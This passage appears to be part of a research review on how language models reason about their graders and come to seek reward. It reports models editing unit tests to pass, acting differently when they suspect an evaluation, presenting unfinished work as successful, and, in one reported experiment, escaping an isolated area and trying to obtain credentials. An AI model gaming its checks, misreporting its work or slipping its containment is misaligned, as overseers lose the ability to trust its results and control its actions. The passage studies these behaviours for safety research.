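The results don't refute Turner's prediction either. The method measures whether a model's beliefs about the grader change its behaviour. It doesn't show whether the model values approval in itself or as a means to something else, and the tests didn't involve altering the reward signal.

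### Reasoning about the grader without being told

The documents supplied beliefs about what the grader preferred, but o3 had already begun to reason about graders during training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied this reasoning in part of the same run. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model is given. For instance, a model asked to fix a program might consider what hidden tests will check.

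Metagaming became more common during training, in both alignment and capability tests. A narrower kind, in which the model mentions that it may be in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on the alignment tests, although training didn't include such tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in the test on falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

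The model's guesses about its grader weren't always right, and it sometimes treated "training" and "evaluation" as interchangeable. So a policy may act on a mistaken guess about its grader, which is a source of error beyond those in the reward model and its judges.

Later training had mixed effects. Between the end of this run and the released o3, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The team can't yet tell whether the model learned better reasons for behaving well or stopped writing the reasoning down. In a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

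The order of training may matter too. A comment on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya as saying that reasoning about reward also increased when they added capabilities training after safety training, though they hadn't studied this in depth.

Metagaming seems rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations in one sample and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another. Both figures cover only reasoning that the models wrote out.

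Some grader awareness may never appear in what the model writes. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that reads the network's internal activity. The monitor detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

Anthropic altered Claude Fable 5's internal activity to suppress its representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This supports Christiano's claim that modelling the grader can increase a model's reward, unless the intervention also disrupted something else the model needed for its tasks.

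### Reflexes that outlast their purpose

Even a model that follows its grader in tests may rely mostly on habit in everyday use. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, in *models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), distinguishes reflexes learned through reward from flexible pursuit of reward. One example is a model that keeps presenting unfinished work as a success, even after readily agreeing that the user dislikes this. A policy trying to satisfy the user would stop, and so would one trying to convince a judge that the user was satisfied.

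A researcher on the metagaming study replied that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, citing the experiments with contrasting documents. Nostalgebraist had already accepted this, and claims only that much of the annoying behaviour in ordinary use doesn't adapt that way. Both can be right, because a policy can be scorer-directed on tasks that resemble its training and act from habit elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as specific to a model and a range of tasks.

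### Whether exploiting a scorer spreads

If a policy learns only a specific trick, such as editing a test file, developers can remove the opportunity to use it. A policy that learns to satisfy whatever scores it would be harder to contain. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this can spread to deception and concealment.

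Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks. Unit tests supplied the reward, and both models learned to edit the tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

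A model that learns to exploit loopholes in training can also engage in more serious misconduct. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, reports that Anthropic trained a model in programming environments with known loopholes. The model learned to exploit them, and in simulated cybersecurity tests it also escaped from an isolated area and tried to obtain credentials. Anthropic had built the environments to study this kind of behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often exploitation leads to such misconduct in normal training.

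Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no such spread in o3. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in that part of the run, and the model showed no misaligned persona, even on tests where other models had shown one. A model can therefore come to reason often about the grader without misbehaving more generally.

A model may learn different things from the same score, depending on whether the rewarded behaviour looks like cheating. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting, which narrows the gap between the behaviour developers intend and the behaviour they reward. It partly reduces how far the effects of rewarding an exploit spread to other behaviour, though the training can still generalise badly.

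Most of this evidence comes from programming and other capabilities training, and the clearest cases of learned exploitation used automatic checks. A commenter on Nostalgebraist's post suggests that when a grader applies many criteria to realistic prompts, a model can't easily predict what will score well, and being useful may be the easiest way to get a high score. That could apply to a reward model trained on people's choices, because what it rewards is harder to infer than what a unit test checks. But such a reward model also has consistent biases, such as favouring answers that are long or agree with the user, and a language model may have learned about these from its training text. To find out whether the kind of scorer makes a difference, researchers could train one copy of a policy against a learned reward model and another against unit tests, then give both the contrasting documents.
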